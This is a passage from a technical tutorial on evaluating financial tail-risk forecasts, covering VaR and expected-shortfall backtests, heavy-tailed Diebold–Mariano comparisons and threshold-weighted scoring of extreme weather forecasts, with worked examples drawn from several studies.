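6. Move the window forward by one day and start again.

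For example, with a threshold of 1.25, σᵤ = 0.55 and ξ = 0.15, the 1% VaR of the residuals is 1.25 + 3.667 × (10^0.15 − 1) = 2.76, compared with 2.33 for a normal distribution, and their ES is 3.68. With a mean of zero and a volatility of 1%, tomorrow's VaR is 2.76% and its ES 3.68%. If the market then falls 5% in a day, with ω = 0.02, a = 0.08 and b = 0.90, the next day's variance is 0.02 + 0.08 × 25 + 0.90 = 2.92. Volatility therefore rises to 1.71% and VaR to 4.72%, although the fitted tail has not changed.

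The parameters of the GPD can also depend directly on predictors. Hambuckers and colleagues tried this with 42 measures of volatility and trading conditions for nine large US stocks. With ordinary maximum likelihood, almost all of the predictors were significant, so in-sample significance would have been a poor guide to which ones to keep. They therefore developed an estimator that sets weak coefficients to zero.

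### Counting exceedances

The most common test of a VaR model counts how often losses exceed the forecast. Kupiec's test, from 1995, asks whether x exceedances in n days are compatible with the stated probability α. It uses the statistic

LR = 2 { x log[x/(nα)] + (n − x) log[(n − x)/(n(1 − α))] }

If the model is correct and the sample is large, this test statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. A 5% test rejects the model if the statistic exceeds 3.84, and a 1% test rejects it above 6.63. Five exceedances of a 1% VaR in 250 days are twice the expected number, but they give a statistic of 1.96, which is too low to reject the model at either level. Seven exceedances give 5.50, which is enough to reject it at the 5% level.

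Kupiec's test ignores the order of the exceedances. Christoffersen's test of 1998 compares the chance of an exceedance on the day after another one with the chance on other days. Suppose a 1% VaR is exceeded exactly 10 times in 1,000 days, but three of the exceedances come the day after another. Kupiec's statistic is zero, a perfect result. But independent exceedances would produce only about 0.1 such cases on average, and Christoffersen's statistic for independence is about 16.5, far above either critical value. Adding the two statistics gives a joint test, known as the conditional coverage test. A third test, by Engle and Manganelli, checks whether the VaR forecast or exceedances several days back help predict the next exceedance.

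Bank regulators adopted a simpler rule, usually called the traffic light, in 1996. As Auer and Mögel describe it, a bank's 1% VaR model is in the green zone if its number of exceedances is below the 95% quantile of the binomial distribution, and in the red zone if it is beyond roughly the 99.99% quantile. The zones for 250 trading days, about a year, are as follows. The probabilities assume independent days.

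| Zone | Exceedances in 250 days | Probability if the true rate is 1% | Probability if it is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 89.2% | 44% |
| Yellow | 5–9 | 10.8% | 53% |
| Red | 10 or more | 0.03% | 3% |

A model whose stated 1% loss threshold is exceeded on 2% of days therefore has a 44% chance of a green result. Most good models pass under this rule, but so do many bad ones, and other tests that count exceedances over 250 days do not do much better. Kupiec's test at the 5% level detects this faulty model only about 24% of the time with 250 days of data, and about 78% of the time with 1,000 days.

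The traffic-light test also penalizes a bank only for too many exceedances. A bank can therefore stay in the green zone by overstating its VaR, although it then has to hold more capital.

### Seven estimators in six markets

Auer and Mögel ran the tests on a much longer sample. They used daily returns from January 1986 to February 2016 for two US stock indices, a commodity index, gold, US government bonds and the dollar–pound exchange rate. Rolling windows of 1,000 days gave 6,869 one-day-ahead forecasts for each series. They applied seven estimators, first to the raw returns and then to returns filtered for changing volatility, as in the McNeil–Frey method.

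Two of the estimators assume a normal or Student-t distribution for all returns. Historical simulation assumes no distribution and uses the tenth-largest loss in the window as the 1% VaR. Two others fit a GPD, one by maximum likelihood and one by L-moments, which are weighted averages of the sorted data. The Box-Cox method uses a distribution that has an extra parameter and includes the GEV and GPD as special cases. The Johnson method simulates many return paths with GPD tails and fits a flexible curve to the worst outcome of each. The table averages the published exceedance rates for the 1% VaR over the six series.

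| Estimator | Raw returns | Filtered returns |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.18% | 1.87% |
| Student-t | 1.50% | 1.21% |
| Historical simulation | 1.32% | 1.08% |
| GPD, maximum likelihood | 1.29% | 1.08% |
| GPD, L-moments | 1.30% | 1.05% |
| Box-Cox | 1.03% | 0.87% |
| Johnson | 0.79% | 0.61% |

Filtering mattered more than the choice between historical simulation and a GPD. For the S&P 500, the GPD fitted to raw returns had an exceedance rate of 1.28% and passed Kupiec's test at the 1% significance level, with a statistic of 5.04. But its exceedances clustered, and Christoffersen's independence statistic was 10.87. Filtering reduced Kupiec's statistic to 0.41 and Christoffersen's to 1.31. The filtered model still failed one version of the Engle–Manganelli test, so its exceedances were partly predictable. When Auer and Mögel tried more elaborate GARCH models as filters, the relative performance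 of the estimators hardly changed.

Filtered historical simulation did as well as the filtered GPD, and Auer and Mögel conclude that calls to replace it with extreme-value methods may be premature. The result is not very surprising, because with 1,000 days of data the 1% quantile lies well inside the sample and the GPD does not need to extrapolate. Its theoretical advantage begins at more extreme quantiles, such as 0.1%, where historical simulation depends on the single worst day. A test at that level would be weak, though, because even 6,869 forecasts should produce only about seven exceedances.

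Good averages over 30 years can also hide bad periods. In the dotcom crash of 2000 and the financial crisis of 2007–2009, exceedance rates tended to be much higher than in the full sample, and average errors reached 100% or more of the stated probabilities.

### A calibrated model is not always the better one

Coverage tests check only calibration, so they cannot rank two models. In the example with two levels of volatility, the fixed VaR of 3.29% and the changing VaR of 1.86% or 4.65% are each exceeded on 1% of days, so Kupiec's test cannot separate them. The quantile loss does separate them, with a long-run average of 0.041 for the fixed VaR and 0.028 for the changing one.

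Coverage tests and average quantile loss can favour different models. Suppose a second analyst follows the changes in volatility correctly but sets every VaR 10% too low. Losses exceed it on 1.8% of days, and a long enough coverage test will reject it. But its average quantile loss is 0.029, far lower than that of the fixed VaR, which has exactly the right exceedance rate. A regulator therefore has reason to reject the second analyst's model, though a bank choosing between the two should prefer it and correct the 10% error.

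For the same reason, a smaller test statistic does not prove that a forecast is better. Auer and Mögel rank the estimators by their average position on the coverage statistics, which measure how closely each estimator matches certain properties of a correct model, not how large its errors are. They also report a loss measure that is zero on days without an exceedance. They acknowledge that this favors cautious estimates. An analyst could reduce the loss to zero by setting an absurdly high VaR, so the measure is not a proper score.

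ES raises a further problem, because no proper scoring rule exists for it alone. Fissler and Ziegel showed in 2016 that VaR and ES can be scored together. One such score, called FZ0, is

score = max(loss − VaR, 0)/(α × ES) + VaR/ES + log(ES) − 1

With a 1% VaR of 3 and an ES of 4, the score is 1.14 on any day without an exceedance. If the loss is 5, the first term adds 2/(0.01 × 4) = 50. At α = 0.5%, the same excess would add 100. A few days with exceedances therefore have a large influence on the average score, and more so further into the tail.

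### Thirteen models of one stock

In a study published in October 2026, Sasaki and Omori used FZ0 on models of IBM shares. The data cover 5,013 trading days from January 2005 to December 2024. They fitted each model once to the whole period for the in-sample comparison, and refitted it on rolling windows of 1,500 days for the backtest, which gave 3,513 one-day-ahead forecasts.

Their own models forecast an expectile. The mean minimizes the average squared error, and an expectile does the same when errors above and below it have different weights. Every expectile coincides with some quantile, so it can serve as the VaR, and if the expected return is zero, multiplying it by a constant gives the ES. The models therefore need no formula for the distribution of returns. They also use prices recorded every three minutes. The "realized quantile" and "realized ES" are a quantile and an ES calculated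 from these prices within one day and scaled up to daily size.

The competing models include other expectile models, GARCH models with normal or Student-t tails, and a "score-driven" model that adjusts its VaR and ES after each return according to FZ0. "Realized" GARCH models also use intraday volatility. None of the thirteen models uses a GPD, so the study does not test the McNeil–Frey method. The table gives average FZ0 scores, and its last column shows how often losses exceeded the 0.5% VaR in the backtest.

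| Model | 5%: in-sample | 5%: backtest | 0.5%: in-sample | 0.5%: backtest | Exceedances of 0.5% VaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New expectile model | 1.072 | 1.100 | 1.915 | 2.057 | 0.63% |
| New model, no intercept | 1.065 | 1.097 | 1.909 | 2.057 | 0.60% |
| New model, with realized ES | 1.072 | 1.101 | 1.919 | 2.054 | 0.60% |
| Expectile, realized variance | 1.137 | 1.184 | 1.940 | 2.075 | 0.63% |
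| Same, plus realized quantile | 1.070 | 1.108 | 1.906 | 2.274 | 0.74% |
| Same, plus realized quantile and ES | 1.070 | 1.124 | 1.913 | 2.150 | 0.71% |
| Older realized expectile model | 1.140 | 1.185 | 1.933 | 2.058 | 0.63% |
| Score-driven | 1.136 | 1.211 | 1.970 | 2.302 | 0.66% |
| GARCH, normal | 1.153 | 1.216 | 2.408 | 2.821 | 1.42% |
| GARCH, Student-t | 1.135 | 1.188 | 2.061 | 2.218 | 0.91% |
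| Realized GARCH, normal | 1.111 | 1.182 | 2.315 | 2.734 | 1.42% |
| Realized GARCH, Student-t | 1.095 | 1.163 | 1.959 | 2.147 | 1.08% |
| Realized quantile and ES, same day | 0.743 | – | 1.422 | – | – |
| Realized quantile and ES, forecast | – | 1.195 | – | 2.884 | 1.77% |

Because the in-sample scores cover more years than the backtest, comparisons between models within a column are safer than comparisons across columns.

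The model that did best in-sample, by a wide margin, takes each day's realized quantile and ES as that day's VaR and ES. Nobody can know these values before the day is over, so the model's lead came from information about the outcome rather than a good description of risk. For the backtest, Sasaki and Omori replaced it with a model that forecasts the two measures from their recent values, and this replacement had the worst score of all at the 0.5% level.

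Among the other twelve models, the two normal GARCH models performed poorly at the 0.5% level even in-sample, because their tails are too thin. In the backtest, losses exceeded their 0.5% VaR nearly three times as often as they should have. At the 5% level, their exceedance rates were 4.0% and 4.3%, which is slightly too cautious, so a test at that level would not have shown how much the models understate extreme losses. Using Student-t tails reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

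At the 0.5% level, the expectile model with realized variance and the realized quantile had the best in-sample score of the twelve models but came ninth in the backtest. A likely reason is that the realized quantile is extremely noisy at this level. A trading day has only 130 three-minute returns, so their 0.5% quantile lies between the worst and the second-worst. Fitting that noise can improve a model's score on past data but doesn't help it predict the next day. The new models also use the realized quantile, but they model it as an imperfect measurement and give it much less weight at 0.5% than at 5%.

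The drop to ninth place is not conclusive by itself. A 0.5% VaR should be exceeded only about 18 times in 3,513 days, and a procedure that removes models significantly worse than the best one kept ten of the thirteen at this level, including this one, compared with five at the 5% level. But the deterioration in the far tail is probably real, because it also appeared in Sasaki and Omori's simulations, which repeated a 1,000-day backtest on 50 artificial data sets. The model's average score at 0.5% was 2.34, compared with 1.96 for the best model, while at 5% the two were close, at 1.41 and 1.36.

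In-sample exceedance rates were even less informative than the scores, because Sasaki and Omori choose the expectile weight in their own models to bring the in-sample rate as close as possible to the target. At the 0.5% level, all three versions had an in-sample rate of 0.499%, or 25 exceedances in 5,013 days. The backtest rates of about 0.6% do test the models, and with so few exceedances they are compatible with 0.5%.

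A good VaR forecast does not guarantee a good ES forecast either. In the backtest, losses exceeded the 5% VaR from the realized GARCH model with Student-t tails on 5.1% of days, almost exactly as intended. The model's ES forecasts failed all three calibration tests at that level, although they had passed all three in-sample.

The new models had the lowest scores at every level in the backtest, which is good evidence for them on this stock. But IBM is only one company, and at the 5% level the best new model beat the strongest competitor by just 0.011.

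### When one extreme day makes another more likely

GARCH models update volatility after every return, including ordinary ones. Tomlinson, Greenwood and Mucha-Kruczyński (2022) tested the idea that only extreme days matter in *2T-POT Hawkes model for left- and right-tail conditional quantile forecasts*. Their model is a Hawkes process, a type first used for earthquakes and their aftershocks. Each return beyond a threshold raises the probability of further extreme returns, and the effect fades exponentially. The model is "two-tailed" because large gains and large losses both have this effect, with different strengths. In an earlier study of the S&P 500, losses raised the probability 2.2 times as much as gains did, but their effect faded 4.6 times as fast.

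The VaR formula is the same as for a fixed GPD, except that two quantities now change from day to day:

VaRₜ = u + (σₜ/ξ) [(pₜ/α)^ξ − 1]

Here pₜ, the day's probability of a loss above the threshold, replaces the constant fraction q, and the scale σₜ rises with recent extreme activity. If pₜ is below α, the VaR lies below the threshold, and the model computes it from a Student-t distribution fitted to the middle of the returns.

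Tomlinson and colleagues compared this model with GARCH-EVT, a version of the McNeil–Frey method, on six stock indices from the United States, Germany, France, Japan and Hong Kong. They estimated the parameters once, on data from 1975 to 2014, and then forecast each day from January 2015 to September 2022. The test was therefore a single split rather than a rolling refit, although the forecasts still responded to new returns.

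They set the threshold at various percentages of the in-sample returns and tested VaR at many probabilities. The table shows how often Kupiec's test rejected each model at the 5% level for VaR on losses at probabilities from 0.25% to 2.5%. Each entry for a single threshold covers 60 tests, one at each of ten probabilities for each of six indices.

| Share of returns beyond the threshold | GARCH-EVT rejected | Hawkes rejected |
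|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 28% |
| 10% | 57% | 35% |
| 20% | 5% | 42% |
| Average of the three | 48% | 35% |

Tomlinson and colleagues conclude that the Hawkes model is more reliably accurate, and the averages support this. But GARCH-EVT with the 20% threshold had by far the fewest rejections. For expected shortfall at the same probabilities, the two models performed about equally well, with 12% of tests rejecting GARCH-EVT and 13% rejecting the Hawkes model.

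The percentages are also less precise than they look, because the 60 tests contain far less information than 60 independent ones would. A loss that exceeds the 0.25% VaR usually exceeds the 2.5% VaR as well, the two American indices share many companies, and the crash of March 2020 hit all six markets. A rejection rate also measures only calibration, so the study doesn't show which model would have had the better average score.

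The comparison does show how much GARCH-EVT can depend on its threshold. An analyst at the end of 2014 could not have known that 20% would work best. The usual choice, going back to McNeil and Frey, is 10%, and Auer and Mögel found that raising or lowering it made their forecasts worse. At 10%, the Hawkes model would have had fewer rejections than GARCH-EVT, 35% against 57%.

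## Exchange-rate losses: when a significance test of two forecasts fails

At the 5% level in the IBM backtest, the best new model beat its strongest competitor by an average of only 0.011 a day, a gap small enough that it could be due to luck. The usual check is the Diebold–Mariano test, published in 1995, which tests whether the true mean difference between the two forecasts' losses is zero. With heavy-tailed data such as exchange rates, or with forecasts far into the tail, the test can show the worse forecast as significantly better.

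### The Diebold–Mariano test

Let dₜ be the score of forecast 1 minus the score of forecast 2 at date t, and let d̄ be its average over n dates. The test statistic is this average divided by its standard error:

DM = d̄ / (s/√n)

Here s² estimates the long-run variance, which is the variance of dₜ plus twice the sum of its covariances with later values. If the two forecasts have the same expected loss, DM approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples. A 5% test therefore rejects equality when DM is above 1.96 or below −1.96. With 1,000 differentials that average 0.02 and have s = 0.25, the statistic is 2.53, so the test rejects equality. If the differentials come in runs that double the long-run variance, the statistic falls to 1.79 and the test no longer rejects equality.

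In short samples, the result can depend on how s is estimated. Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, compare 40 quarterly survey forecasts of US output growth with a forecast of no change. The original test gives a statistic of 2.79 and rejects equality, but four versions designed to better control false rejections in small samples do not.

Diebold stresses in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (2015) that the test was meant for comparing forecasts, not models. With short records, a simpler but wrong model can forecast better than the correct one, and the test should then favour the simpler model.

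### Why the test needs finite variance

The normal limit comes from the central limit theorem, which requires the loss differentials to have finite variance. If they do, no single day matters much in a long sample.

Suppose forecast 1 beats forecast 2 by 1 point on 999 days out of 1,000 and loses by 999 points on the remaining day. The true mean differential is zero. But 61% of 500-day samples contain no bad day, and forecast 1 then appears better by exactly 1 point every day, with no variation. More data solves the problem in this example because the variance is finite, and 100,000 days would contain about 100 bad ones. If the tail exponent κ is below 2, the variance is infinite and more data does not help in the same way. A longer sample brings rarer and larger values, which affect its total as much as the earlier ones affected the shorter sample's total. With κ = 1.5, a sample 100 times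 as long typically has a largest value about 22 times as large.

Heavy-tailed outcomes produce heavy-tailed losses. The quantile loss rises in proportion to the forecast error, so it has the same tail exponent as the error. Squaring an error with tail exponent κ halves the exponent, because e² exceeds x only when the size of e exceeds √x, and the probability of that falls in proportion to x^(−κ/2). Daily stock returns have a tail exponent of about 3 by a common estimate, so squared returns have an exponent of about 1.5. If the forecast is of volatility measured from squared returns, the squared forecast error may have an exponent of 0.75. When the exponent is below 1, the mean loss is infinite, so "equal expected loss" no longer has a clear meaning.

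Part of the tail can cancel when one loss is subtracted from the other. If a loss y exceeds two VaR forecasts q₁ and q₂, the difference in quantile loss is

τ(y − q₁) − τ(y − q₂) = τ(q₂ − q₁)

and y has dropped out. As Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, points out, the difference can never be larger than the gap between the forecasts. A heavy tail in the differential therefore has to come from the forecasts themselves. GARCH forecasts can supply one, because they are proportional to a volatility that jumps after every large return and has a power-law tail of its own.

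Infinite variance seems to occur in practice. Yamashita (2021), in *Forecast Comparison Tests Under Fat-Tails*, estimated tail exponents for the loss differentials in earlier comparisons of volatility forecasts and found values around or below 2.

### How often the test rejects a true null

Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026), in *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing*, showed that when κ is between 1 and 2, the statistic's distribution approaches that of a ratio of two "stable" random variables instead of a normal distribution. Stable distributions are the limits that sums of heavy-tailed values approach. The numerator comes from the sum of the differentials, and the denominator from the square root of their sum of squares. The same few extreme values dominate both, so the two grow at the same rate and their ratio has a limiting distribution.

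The test statistic's distribution depends on κ, on how extremes cluster in time, and on what share of them are positive. If positive and negative extremes are equally common, the normal critical values work fairly well. If most extremes are positive, the other values must average slightly below zero for the overall mean to be zero. Many samples then contain too few large positive values, which makes their average negative and their standard error too small. The normal approximation assumes that the statistic has a mean of zero, but for independent observations with 90% of extremes positive, Frederiksen and colleagues' formula puts the mean of the limiting distribution at about −0.1 for κ = 1.9, −0.6 for κ = 1.5 and −4.7 for κ = 1.1.

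Positive extremes mean that forecast 1 occasionally has a very large loss. Forecast 1 then tends to come out significantly better in the test, although the two forecasts are equally good.

Frederiksen and colleagues simulated series in which each value depends partly on the previous one and the true mean is zero. They drew 10,000 samples for each case. The table shows how often a 5% test rejected the true null when 90% of the extremes were positive. The last two columns are for the subsampling test described below.

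| Tail exponent κ | Standard, n = 1,000 | Standard, n = 100,000 | Subsampling, n = 1,000 | Subsampling, n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 71.2% | 70.6% | 50.4% | 15.1% |
| 1.3 | 35.2% | 33.0% | 15.3% | 6.0% |
| 1.5 | 18.0% | 16.3% | 8.3% | 4.9% |
| 1.7 | 11.1% | 8.1% | 6.1% | 4.3% |
| 1.9 | 8.0% | 6.0% | 4.6% | 4.0% |

At κ = 1.1, the standard test rejects a true null about 70% of the time whether it has 1,000 observations or 100,000. This is the worst case in the study, and it occurs only with both a very heavy tail and strong asymmetry. With symmetric extremes, the rejection rate stayed between 3.0% and 7.6%.

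### Subsampling

Subsampling replaces the normal critical values with ones taken from shorter stretches of the same data. Frederiksen and colleagues use the following steps.

1. Compute T = Σdₜ / √(Σdₜ²) for the whole sample. This is similar to the DM statistic but makes no correction for covariances.
2. Choose a block length b. They use 1.5√n, rounded down.
3. Compute the same statistic for every block of b consecutive observations, from 1 to b, from 2 to b + 1, and so on.
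4. Sort the block statistics and find their 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles.
5. Reject equality if T lies outside these two limits.

The method works because, under the null, the statistic for a long block has nearly the same distribution as the statistic for the whole sample. If that distribution is lopsided, the limits will be too. The analyst does not need to know κ, or even whether the variance is finite. Frederiksen and colleagues prove that the false rejection rate approaches 5% as the sample grows, provided b also grows, but more slowly than n.

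As the table shows, the rejection rate can approach 5% slowly. With κ = 1.1 and 1,000 observations, the blocks are only 47 observations long, and the subsampling test still rejects a true null half the time. When κ is 1.5 or more, the test is reasonably accurate at every sample size tried.

### Ten risk forecasts for the Korean won

Frederiksen and colleagues applied both tests to forecasts of the 5% VaR for the daily exchange rate between the South Korean won and the US dollar. After removing days with zero return, they had 2,225 days from the 1990s for estimation and 6,333 days from 2000 to 2025 for testing.

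Three of the ten methods are historical simulation, based on the last 125, 250 or 500 daily returns. The paper labels them "rolling window", but this describes how the methods forecast, not how the test was designed. Frederiksen and colleagues estimated the other seven methods' parameters once, on the 1990s data, and kept them fixed for the next 26 years, though the forecasts still responded to each day's return.

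Four of these seven methods are GARCH models. Three of the four differ only in the distribution they use for the standardized residuals: normal, skewed Student-t or the residuals' own empirical distribution. The parameters of the fourth minimize a joint score for VaR and expected shortfall, from the same family as FZ0. The other three methods are score-driven models.

By the standard test, the GARCH model fitted to the joint score was significantly better than each of its nine rivals. The table compares it with six of them. A positive statistic means the rival had the higher average loss.

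| Rival | DM statistic | T | Subsampled limits for T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical, 125 days | 2.96 | 3.42 | −1.98 to 3.61 |
| Historical, 250 days | 3.20 | 3.98 | −2.11 to 4.89 |
| Historical, 500 days | 3.76 | 5.23 | −2.09 to 6.29 |
| GARCH, skewed Student-t | 4.86 | 4.14 | −1.76 to 1.79 |
| GARCH, empirical residuals | 3.20 | 2.75 | −2.14 to 1.77 |
| Score-driven, one factor | 5.50 | 6.56 | −1.05 to 3.35 |

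For the 500-day method, the DM statistic of 3.76 is far beyond 1.96. The corresponding T is larger, at 5.23, but it lies within its own limits of −2.09 and 6.29, so the subsampling test does not reject equality. The same is true of the other two historical methods. The test rejects equality for the other three competing methods in the table.

The test could not rule out that the 500-day method and the GARCH model are equally good, but it does not show that they are. The 500-day method had the higher average loss over 26 years, and its T is much closer to the upper limit than to zero.

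There is good evidence that the standard test is unreliable here. The differentials between these two methods had an estimated tail exponent of about 1.5, and about 86% of the largest 1% were positive. The quantile loss explains much of this asymmetry. Suppose volatility has jumped, so the GARCH VaR is 2 points above the 500-day historical VaR. If the day's loss exceeds both, the historical method's quantile loss is higher by 0.95 × 2 = 1.9. If it exceeds neither, the GARCH model's quantile loss is higher by only 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. But in the simulations with a similar exponent and asymmetry, the standard test's false rejection rate was 16–18%, far below the headline figure of 70%.

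The subsampled limits are also hard to interpret. In the simulations, mostly positive extremes push the statistic towards negative values when the null is true, but the limits for the 500-day method extend further on the positive side. One reason may be that the algorithm does not subtract the overall average from each block, so a real advantage for the GARCH model raises the limits along with T. Another is probably persistence. For up to two years after a crisis, a 500-day window still contains the crisis losses, which keeps its VaR high and slightly worsens its score on every quiet day. A 119-day block, the length used here, with the same small positive differential every day would have a statistic of √119, or 10.9. The sample contains only about 53 separate blocks, so one or two such periods could largely determine the upper limit.

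If that is what happened, the wide limits partly reflect long runs of small differences, and the case against the standard ranking is weaker than it seems. Frederiksen and colleagues also describe a confidence interval that does subtract the average, which would help distinguish these explanations. They write about emerging-market currencies, but the results are for one exchange rate at one VaR level.

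### Too few days beyond the forecast

The Diebold–Mariano test can also fail when the variance is finite, if the test period contains too few exceedances. Bauer (2025), in *Evaluating Financial Tail Risk Forecasts*, measured this by simulating returns with changing volatility and Student-t tails with four degrees of freedom. One forecaster used the true model, while the other had the right volatility but assumed normal tails. Bauer ran a two-sided 5% test on 10,000 simulated samples of each length. The first figure in each cell of the table shows how often the true model came out significantly better, and the second shows how often the wrong model did.

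| Forecast and score | 251 days | 500 days | 1,000 days | 2,500 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% VaR, quantile loss | 0.5% / 10.1% | 1.0% / 5.5% | 2.6% / 3.1% | 8.6% / 0.8% |
| 1% VaR and ES, joint score | 1.1% / 10.5% | 2.9% / 4.3% | 9.1% / 1.2% | 34.3% / 0.1% |
| 2.5% VaR and ES, joint score | 1.0% / 10.5% | 2.4% / 4.7% | 6.8% / 1.5% | 24.6% / 0.2% |
| 10% VaR, quantile loss | 26.9% / 0.1% | 33.4% / 0.0% | 47.6% / 0.0% | 72.7% / 0.0% |

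With one year of data, a significant result for the 1% VaR favoured the wrong model about 20 times as often as the true one. With two years, significant results still favoured the wrong model more often at both the 1% and 2.5% levels. Even ten years of data were rarely enough to identify the true model from the 1% VaR alone, though adding expected shortfall helped.

The reason is easiest to see with constant volatility. If the standard deviation is 1%, the true 1% VaR is 2.65% and the normal model's is 2.33%. The normal model's quantile loss is lower by 0.01 × 0.32 = 0.0032 on any day when the loss is below 2.33%. The true model's is lower by 0.99 × 0.32 ≈ 0.32 on a day when the loss exceeds 2.65%, so one such day offsets 99 quiet ones. A year should contain about 2.5 days with losses above 2.65%, but the actual number varies a lot.

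In a year whose largest loss is 2.4% and whose other losses are all below 2.33%, the normal model scores better on 250 of the 251 days, always by the same amount. Because the differentials hardly vary, the standard error is tiny and the test statistic is about 10 in favour of the wrong model. If the largest loss were 3% instead, the statistic would be 1.5, still in favour of the wrong model. With three losses above 2.65% and none between the two forecasts, the statistic would favour the true model, but it would be only 0.3. It would take eight such losses for the true model to score significantly better, and the chance of that in one year is about 0.4%.

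A lack of large losses moves the average towards the wrong model and shrinks the standard error at the same time. Large losses increase the true model's lead, but they also raise the standard error. Changing volatility worsens the problem because it gives each day a different weight. In Bauer's simulations with a year of data, it raised the share of significant wins for the wrong model at the 1% level from 3.8% to 10.1%.

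At the 10% level, the normal model overstates VaR instead of understating it, giving 1.28% when the true value is 1.08%, so it scores worse on quiet days. The better results in the last row of the table are therefore due partly to this reversal and partly to the larger number of exceedances.

Bauer also tested a forecaster who knows the true distribution but reports its 2% VaR as the 1% VaR. With constant volatility, the true forecast scored significantly better in only 2.5% of one-year samples and 18% of 1,000-day samples. Kupiec's coverage test detects the same fault at least four times as often. An analyst who only wants to know whether a VaR forecast is exceeded too often should count exceedances instead of comparing scores.

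### Exceedances as the real sample size

Coelho's paper, published in October 2026, generalizes Bauer's finding. When the outcome stays within both forecasts, the difference in their scores depends only on the forecasts and can be calculated in advance. Only the exceedances add new information, and their number is the effective sample size. Coelho proves that if exceedances are scarce enough, the standard test will usually favor the less cautious forecast, regardless of which is better.

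In simulations with two equally good prediction intervals, a two-sided 5% test should favour the narrower one 2.5% of the time. With 99% intervals and 250 observations, the test favoured the narrower one in 12.0% of samples for normal data and 18.6% for heavy-tailed data. The rate was more than double the intended rate in every simulated case where fewer than 25 outcomes were expected to fall outside the narrower interval, and in some heavy-tailed cases where up to 63 were expected to. A calibrated 1% VaR would take 2,500 trading days, or ten years, to produce 25 exceedances.

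Two common small-sample corrections changed these rates by at most 1.5 percentage points, because they adjust the standard error, whereas the problem comes from skewness. A bootstrap worked much better. It draws many new samples from the observed differentials, computes the statistic for each, and takes the critical values from these statistics. With the bootstrap, the rate was at most 3.6% in all but one case, where it was 6.4%.

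Coelho looked for the same bias in real forecasts, using six models of VaR and expected shortfall for seven stock indices between 2000 and 2026. For each pair of models, Coelho ran the test on separate 250-day windows and compared every significant result with the ranking on all the other days. At the 2.5% level, 73% of the significant results favoured the less cautious model. Of these, 18.4% contradicted the ranking on the other days, compared with 6.9% of the results that favoured the more cautious model. With bootstrap critical values, these two contradiction rates were 12.9% and 9.5%.

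The ranking on the other days is only a proxy for the true ranking, since one model may really have been better in a particular year. The windows also overlap across indices and share the same crises, so the 11.5-point gap is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 19.7. But its direction agrees with the theory and with Bauer's simulations.

Expected shortfall (ES) poses a further problem that no choice of critical values can fix. Coelho proves that, without an assumption about how large losses can get, no valid test can establish that the less cautious of two ES forecasts is better, though a test can establish that it is worse. This is because, when the less cautious forecast is better, adding a tiny probability of an enormous loss would make the other forecast better, yet a sample of realistic length would almost certainly look the same.

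Each available remedy deals with only part of the problem. Yamashita notes that the usual bootstrap theory, like the normal approximation, assumes finite variance. Subsampling does not, but its blocks must contain enough exceedances to be informative. The 119-day blocks in the won study should contain about six exceedances of a 5% VaR, but only about one of a 1% VaR. An analyst comparing 1% VaR forecasts for the won would therefore have good reason to distrust all three methods, even with 26 years of data.

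## Record-breaking weather: scoring only the extreme cases

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) showed that scoring forecasts only on days that turned out to be extreme favours people who always predict disaster. A skilful forecaster then has to choose between an honest forecast and a good score. Ignoring the other days seems natural because a few extreme days supply most of the information in a comparison of tail forecasts. The public often does this after a financial crash or a storm, when people ask who predicted it.

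### An honest forecaster and an alarmist

Suppose the temperature reaches 40 °C on 5% of summer days and 30 °C on all the others, and nobody can tell in advance which it will be. An honest forecaster gives 40 °C a probability of 5% every day, and an alarmist gives it 90%. Between 30 and 40 °C, the honest forecaster's cumulative distribution is 0.95 and the alarmist's is 0.10. On a 40 °C day, the CRPS is 10 × 0.95² = 9.03 for the honest forecaster and 10 × 0.10² = 0.10 for the alarmist. On a 30 °C day, it is 10 × 0.05² = 0.03 for the honest forecaster and 10 × 0.90² = 8.10 for the alarmist.

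Over 100 days, five of them hot, the honest forecaster's average score is 0.48 and the alarmist's is 7.70, where lower is better. But if an analyst scores only the five hot days, the alarmist's score is 90 times better.

Using a different proper score would not help. Let g be the true density, S any proper score and w(y) a weight that depends on the outcome. The expected weighted score of a forecast F is

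∫ w(y) g(y) S(F, y) dy = c ∫ h(y) S(F, y) dy

where h(y) = w(y)g(y)/c and c = ∫ w(y)g(y) dy. The integral on the right is the expected score of F if outcomes had density h instead of g. Because S is proper, the best forecast is h, so a forecaster who believes g gains by stating something else. Scoring only the extreme cases amounts to setting w to 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. The best forecast is then the distribution of outcomes given that an extreme occurs, which in the example means a 100% probability of 40 °C every day.

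### Weighting thresholds instead of outcomes

The threshold-weighted CRPS, which Gneiting and Ranjan proposed in 2011, puts the weight inside the integral:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) [F(z) − 1{y ≤ z}]² dz

Here z runs over all possible thresholds, and the analyst fixes w(z) before seeing any outcomes. At each z, the squared gap is a proper score for the probability that the outcome is at most z, so a weighted sum of these gaps is also proper. To focus on the upper tail, the analyst can set w(z) to 1 above a level r and 0 below it. Days without an extreme still count, because a forecast that put too much probability above r scores worse on those days.

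With r = 35 °C, the two forecasters score as follows.

| Forecaster | 40 °C day | 30 °C day | Average over 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 4.51 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Alarmist | 0.05 | 4.05 | 3.85 |

Lerch and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation with 10,000 cases. Each outcome was the sum of a predictable part, with variance 1/3, and noise, with variance 2/3. The "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part. The "unconditional" forecaster knew only the overall distribution, a standard normal. The "extremist" forecaster also knew the predictable part but added 2.5 to every forecast. The threshold r was 1.64, which 5% of outcomes exceed.

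| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, top 5% only | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

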